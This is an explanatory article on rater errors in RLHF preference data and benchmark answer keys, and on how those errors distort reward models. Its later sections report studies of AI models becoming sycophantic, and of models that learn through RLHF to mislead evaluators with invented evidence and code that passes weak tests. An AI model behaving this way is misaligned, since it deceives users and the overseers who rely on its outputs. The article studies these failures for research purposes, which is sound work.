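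In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted or undermined about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

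Both figures are uncertain because FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and because the exam's rules allowed contributors to draw on unpublished research, so an answer that conflicts with the literature may still be right. But even the lower figure is high for an answer key that experts had reviewed twice.

The first filter probably made the reviewers' job much harder. A model that answers a question correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so nearly every question with a wrong key passes the difficulty check. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. If each attempt were a separate question and only 5% had wrong keys, those 3,500 questions would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that passed and went to reviewers.

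RLHF projects can create the same problem. If a company sends only surprising labels for review, or builds a test from items where its models disagree with the raters, the share of wrong labels will be much higher than in ordinary work. Reviewers need to know this and have enough time to solve each item themselves.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the exam, used a stricter process. Experts from two outside suppliers verified and revised the questions, with adjudicators inside the project. Auditors checked separately whether the question was clear, the answer was right and the explanation led to that answer. They had to mark an item as faulty when in doubt. If several strong AI models all failed a question, experts could audit it again for hidden assumptions or a wrong answer key. The experts, not the models, decided which answers were correct.

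### Review compared with blind rating

A company that can pay for a second rater has to decide whether that rater should see the first label. Suppose raters get 25% of two-option factual questions wrong, which is plausible for demanding work. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a plan for a trial of data-extraction software, cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for one person extracting medical data, counting even small discrepancies.

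With review, the share of wrong labels at the end is:

errors left = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of first labels that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct labels that the reviewer overturns. If e is 25%, c is 40% and f is 5%, review reduces the error rate from 25% to 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 18.75%.

The alternative is to have two raters label each item without seeing each other's labels, and to call in a third, equally skilled rater when they differ. If the raters' errors are independent, this leaves 15.6% of labels wrong, the same as in the earlier example of a vote among three such raters. The first two raters disagree on 37.5% of items, so the average item needs 2.375 ratings.

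| Process | Wrong labels left | Judgments per item |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 25% | 1 |
| One rater and a reviewer | 18.75% | 2 |
| Two blind raters, and a third when they differ | 15.6% | 2.375 |

Review leaves fewer errors than blind rating when the reviewer catches more than 52.5% of the mistakes, if the rate of wrongly overturned labels stays at 5%. The grammar reviewers may have caught more than that, but the figures of 61% and 68% are only upper limits on their catch rates, and these reviewers had trained for months.

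A reviewer who is only as skilled as the first rater can't lower the error rate just by ignoring the first label. If each of them is wrong 25% of the time, a reviewer who replaces every label with their own corrects 75% of the errors but spoils 25% of the correct labels, so the error rate stays at 25%. It also stays at 25% if the reviewer approves everything. Review helps only when the reviewer can tell which labels to change, perhaps because they have a better source or because the first rater's written reason contains an obvious mistake.

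Review can make good work worse, so a company that pays to have all its best raters' labels reviewed could end up with more errors. If the first raters are wrong on only 5% of items and the reviewer performs as before, the reviewer corrects 20 labels in every 1,000 but introduces about 48 new errors. The error rate rises from 5% to 7.75%.

The case for blind rating depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose that, of every 25 mistakes, 20 are ones that any rater would make because the wrong response reads better. Two blind raters, with a third when needed, would then leave about 21% of labels wrong. A reviewer fooled by the same responses would do no better, but one who has looked up the facts could catch many of these errors. Money would then be better spent on a better-informed reviewer than on another rater who would make the same mistakes.

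The time each process takes can also affect which one to choose. If reviewing takes half as long as rating, a rating and a review together take 1.5 times as long as a single rating, compared with 2.375 times for the blind process, so the same budget covers 58% more items. Reviewing took about half as long as rating for IBM's long conversations. The saving is likely to be smaller for preference labels, because a conscientious reviewer has to read the prompt and both responses, which is most of the work of rating.

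A company can have the reviewer rate each item before seeing the first label, and have the two raters exchange written reasons only if they disagree. This takes more work than a quick approval, but it preserves two independent labels. If the raters still disagree, a third person can judge the item before seeing their names or choices.

The numbers in the formula are easy to measure. The company can put 100 labels it knows are wrong and a larger number it knows are right into the ordinary review queue, then count how many of each the reviewers change. With 100 planted errors, the margin on the catch rate is about 10 percentage points. To measure anchoring, the company can also hide the first label on a random tenth of the queue. If reviewers match 92% of the labels they can see and 70% of the ones they can't, the 22-point gap comes from seeing the label, and the company can use the gold labels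 to check how often seeing it led reviewers to the right answer.

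## What faulty labels do to a reward model

Web search, discussion and review all leave some wrong labels in the data. The harm to a reward model depends on how many there are, but even more on whether raters make the same errors. The model can learn a shared error as if it were correct, whereas random errors mostly weaken what it learns.

Researchers have trained thousands of reward models on faulty labels, so the evidence here is more direct than the evidence on discussion or review. In most of these experiments, they used software to flip the labels or simulate the raters. The results show how a given pattern of errors affects a reward model, but not which patterns real labelling teams produce.

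### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, and each label has a chance e of flipping, perhaps because a tired rater clicks the wrong button. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the label doesn't flip, which has probability p(1 − e), or the rater prefers B and it does, which has probability (1 − p)e. Together they give the share of labels that favour A:

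observed share = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 68% of the labels favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that fits these labels is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, instead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap almost halves, but A still scores higher until the flip rate reaches 50%, when every pair looks like a tie. Below that rate, more labels can make up for the noise. In this example, a company needs roughly three times as many to be equally sure that raters prefer A.

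Flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. If 99% of raters reject a dangerous answer, the true reward gap is 4.6, more than three times the gap for an 80% preference. With 20% of labels flipped, the gaps fall to 1.35 and 0.75, so an answer that almost everyone rejects no longer stands out much from one that a fifth of raters like.

### Errors that raters share

Now suppose that raters add 1.39 points to a response for being accurate and 2 points for confident wording, whether or not the answer is right. When they compare an accurate but hedged response with a confident wrong one, the accurate response scores 0.61 points lower (2 − 1.39), so only 35% of raters choose it. With 100 labels, the company would measure that share to within about 9 percentage points. With 10,000, it would measure the share to within 1 point and become more certain of a ranking that is still wrong.

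The reward model also applies the bonus for confidence to prompts that no rater has seen. The AI model can then get this bonus on any topic, including those where it can't answer correctly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that shared errors can come from raters' condition at the time, such as strain after hours of distressing material, as well as from lasting tastes. In their formula, the share of labels for A is an average over the states raters were in while labelling. If those states vary independently around a stable preference, they act like random noise. If many raters spend months under the same strain, the average moves, and collecting more labels under those conditions won't correct the shift.

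Correlation between raters' errors also makes their average rating less precise. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of their ratings is about as precise as that of 9 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results. They propose checking whether AI models offer unusually quick and strong emotional validation, which raters under psychological strain might have rewarded. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare AI responses. To trace such validation back to the labels, researchers would need records of raters' workloads, breaks and earlier tasks, which preference datasets usually lack.

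Training can amplify a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Roughly, training makes a model agree more if, among the responses it already writes, those that agree with the user earn higher rewards on average. A small bias in the labels can start this shift, because the model learns to write more of whatever scores well.

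### What vote counting does to the gap

Majority voting widens the reward gaps a model learns, whereas random noise shrinks them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. If every rater's label goes into the training data, the model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the data instead contains only the majority label of five raters for each item, A wins 68% of the time and the gap is 0.77. With 25 raters per item and the same underlying preferences, A would win 85% of the time and the gap would be 1.7.

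For a factual question, this widening can be useful. In the earlier example, 80% of raters preferred A, but random flips reduced A's share of the labels to 68%. A majority of five such labels favours A 81% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.45, close to the original 1.39. But 68% could equally be a real split with no errors in it, in which case voting would exaggerate the preference. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which case applies.

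The size of the gap doesn't matter if the company only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that any reward that keeps the true order will pick the same winner.

The size of the reward gap between two responses, A and B, matters in reinforcement learning because the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the AI model. If β is 0.2, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 8, and a gap of 0.77 by about 46.

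If a consensus process always returns A, the reward gap keeps growing until training ends. Unanimous labels also no longer show which preferences were strong. Suppose 80% of raters prefer accurate answers and 60% prefer a warm tone. Independent labels give gaps of 1.39 and 0.41, so accuracy counts for more when the two conflict. Using the majority label of five raters roughly doubles both gaps but barely changes their ratio. If discussion makes both preferences unanimous, the labels contain no evidence that accuracy mattered more.

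### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped up to 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH data and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The noise formula predicts this halving at 22% for a preference of 80% and 15% for one of 95%, so the smaller model behaved roughly as expected and the larger model's gap shrank less than expected.

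Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the label, was much less sensitive. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it was still above 61%. Wu warns that a company tracking only accuracy would miss the damage. It would miss the damage to the gap, but accuracy falls so little because random errors mostly leave the order within each pair intact.

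To see whether the damage affected which responses the reward models chose, Wu had each model choose from up to 64 AI-written responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the unflipped labels then scored the choices. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the choices improved on a random pick. At 50% they were no better than random, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. But the model trained on those labels still gave higher scores to the responses it chose when it had more to choose from, so its own scores wrongly suggested that its choices were improving.

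The correlation between the reward model's score for a response and the response's length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. A reward model that learns nothing useful from its labels may score responses by length instead.

The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is worrying because raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Wu suggests this happened because close pairs contribute most to learning, though other work has found that models learn almost nothing from close pairs alone. Wu also flipped every label in the chosen group, but real raters are unlikely to get every close pair wrong.

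Raters may not notice a flipped label even when asked to justify it. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between AI responses. On some trials, the next page secretly presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that the recorded label is the one the rater meant, especially if the rater writes it afterward. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, but people found the bug only months after the dataset's release, by reading examples.

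Sun and colleagues used more than 12,000 training runs to compare ways of collecting labels and learning from them. Existing reward models served as the raters, with error rates from 5% to 38% and more errors on pairs of responses that were close in quality. The researchers tested each new reward model by having it choose the best of 500 responses. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, a simpler method was more robust. It trains a classifier to predict from a single response whether that response won or lost its comparison.

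Reward models also improved when the simulated raters compared responses to different prompts, especially if the responses to each prompt were similar. A simulated rater can do this easily because it has a score for every response, but a person may struggle to say whether an answer about the Suez Canal is better than a poem.

These simulated raters were more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, however close. Their errors could change the size of a gap but not reverse it, so the experiment can't show how well either training method works when raters share a bias.

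### What disputed pairs teach

Real datasets contain errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Wang and colleagues, whose ten reward models contradicted about a quarter of the HH labels, sorted the training pairs by how strongly those models supported the label. They split the sorted pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each.

| Support for the original label | Result of training on that group alone |
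|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing on held-out pairs |
| Next 20% | About as good as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing, though the top tenth was not the best group |

The reward models fitted the top 10% of pairs very quickly, apparently by learning surface patterns. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the bottom 20%, those pairs became useful training data.

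This suggests that many of the labels were wrong, but the test is partly circular. The bottom groups contain the pairs that contradict most of the dataset, so a model trained on them will do badly on other pairs from the same dataset. That would happen whether the labels were mistakes or a consistent minority view.

The repairs made the final AI model more harmless but only slightly more helpful. Wang and colleagues tried four combinations of reversing suspect labels, softening labels and requiring wider score gaps for clear preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models won 22% to 69% of harmlessness comparisons against the ordinary model and lost 6% to 10%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, they won 20% to 28% and lost 16% to 21%.

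Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used disagreement between people instead of between models. They selected four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons, one with the highest agreement between raters, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the least accurate.

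Another test compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The high-agreement model matched the experts best on whether a summary was faithful to its source, while the model trained on a range of agreement levels matched them best on coherence and on whether a summary included the important content. Unanimous pairs may mostly contain obvious differences, so a model trained only on them has little chance to learn subtler ones.

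Training on pairs with a range of agreement may have worked better than training on high-agreement pairs partly because of the test. The held-out pairs were a random sample, so they resembled the range and random sets more closely than the other two. Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs by agreement and didn't change the labels. Their result is a reason to keep disputed pairs in the training data, but it doesn't show what happens when annotators discuss a disputed pair and reach unanimous agreement.

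### Methods that repair random noise

If a company knows the error rate, it can run the noise formula backward:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

An observed share of 68% with an error rate of 20% implies a true share of 80%. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the company wrongly assumed 10%, it would get 72.5%, and if it assumed 30%, it would get 95%. For factual questions, the company can estimate the error rate from a sample of gold labels.

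Soft labels avoid treating a split vote as certain by recording the share of raters who chose each response. If three of five raters choose A, the training penalty is 60% of the penalty for a label of A plus 40% of the penalty for a label of B, and it is lowest when the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Soft labels require the raters' independent labels, or at least the vote count.

Label smoothing is a cruder version for datasets with one label per item. It treats every label as, say, 90% certain, whether the item is disputed or clear. Training then no longer pushes the reward gap above ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

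Another approach gives more weight to reliable raters. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first estimate the true preference on each item from the labels and the raters' assumed error rates. They then re-estimate each rater's error rates from those preferences, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. They drop tied items from the training set and give the others more weight when reliable raters agree.

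With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous item gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51. A lower weight makes the training step smaller but, unlike a soft label, leaves the target as a win for A. If every similar item carries the label A, the gap keeps growing, but more slowly.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with several labels per item, using two AI models and three training methods. Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, and four of the gains were statistically significant. In one comparison, the score rose from 43.7% with ordinary training to 46.6% with the method. Weighting items without first estimating raters' reliability gave 42.5%, so most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. With those estimates, 29% of the data was discarded as ties, compared with 12% without them. These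 experiments trained the AI model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

The method requires a record of which rater gave each label. One of the datasets had no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater. Scores still improved, but if different people filled the same position, its reliability estimate doesn't describe any individual rater.

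Pan and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need repeated labels or rater identities. It looks for responses that are similar in meaning but have conflicting labels, and leaves the worst conflicts out of training. The company only has to estimate what share of labels to leave out. They tested the method by flipping labels in three datasets that rate each response separately. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the average squared error of the predicted ratings from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset, 0.120 to 0.107 on another and 0.089 to 0.057 on the third. Fifteen older methods also beat ordinary training on all three datasets, but by smaller margins.

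Training with the cleaner rewards slightly raised two final AI models' scores on a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745 for one and from 0.953 to 0.965 for the other.

| Method | What the company needs besides one label per item |
|---|---|
| Reversing the noise formula | The error rate |
| Label smoothing | Nothing |
| Soft labels | Independent labels or vote counts |
| Reliability weighting | Independent labels and rater identities |
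| Dropping conflicting labels (Pan and colleagues) | An estimate of the share of bad labels |
| Reversing labels that models reject (Wang and colleagues) | Several trained reward models |

A company that stores only consensus labels can't use soft labels or reliability weighting, even if its raters originally disagreed in informative ways.

### Mistakes that every rater makes

None of these methods can correct a mistake that every rater shares. Most of them find errors by looking for conflicts between raters, between labels on similar responses, or between a label and a model trained on the other labels, and a shared mistake creates no such conflict.

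Suppose five raters all prefer a well-written answer that wrongly says the Suez Canal opened in 1859. The soft label is 100% for the wrong answer, and reliability weighting gives the item its highest weight. If a sixth rater looks up the date and chooses the answer that says 1869, reliability weighting counts the disagreement as evidence that the sixth rater is unreliable. Pan and colleagues' method may discard that rater's label because it conflicts with the labels on similar pairs. They acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as correct labels do.

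The noise formula doesn't help either, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A company could subtract a bias if it knew the size, such as the 2 points for confident wording in the earlier example. But measuring the bias requires gold labels from people who checked the facts, and the bias won't show up if those people share the raters' taste for confident answers.

A good web search can correct such a mistake because it brings in information that the labels don't contain.

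### When a model learns to convince

If raters can't tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, training may make an AI model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems, both of which have known answers. The story experiments used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the programming experiments, the reward depended on passing each program's two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked the code.

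Next, 35 hired evaluators judged the story answers, with a 3-minute limit, and 10 hired students judged the programs, with a 10-minute limit. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the AI model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
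|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

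A later re-examination casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

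Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, full stories and a newer AI model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking (here, reward rising while accuracy falls). When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but they still found no reward hacking. The missing text therefore explains why the models failed to learn the right answers, but it may not explain all of the original result.

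Wen replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction. Chandna's team reran only one of the three setups and used no human judges.

Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for the models they trained, but it is weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect, because the AI model could rarely learn the right answer. The finding is more useful as evidence about labelling without access to the facts, since a reward model that isn't given the story is in much the same position as a rater with no time to look anything up.

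*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements became more common. Satisfaction ratings reward answers that please the reader, so this is not a test of trained raters following an accuracy guideline.

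### From a labelling step to a reward model

None of these studies measured how a web search, a discussion or a peer review affects the trained reward model. To measure that, researchers would have to train one reward model on the labels from before the step and another on the labels from after it, keeping everything else the same.

Gooding and Mansoor note that researchers on OpenAI's summarization project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Gooding and Mansoor trained their reward models on the votes already in the dataset, not on labels from those discussions, so it is unknown whether the extra agreement would have made a reward model better, worse or only more confident in its predictions.

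A direct test would be fairly simple for a company that already stores both sets of labels. It could train several reward models on each set, since results vary between training runs, and compare them on gold labels. It should also train a third group of models on extra independent labels that cost as much as the discussion did. On questions of taste, it should check whether each reward gap matches the split among fresh raters, because a model can score well on accuracy even if it treats a 60% preference as a near-certainty.
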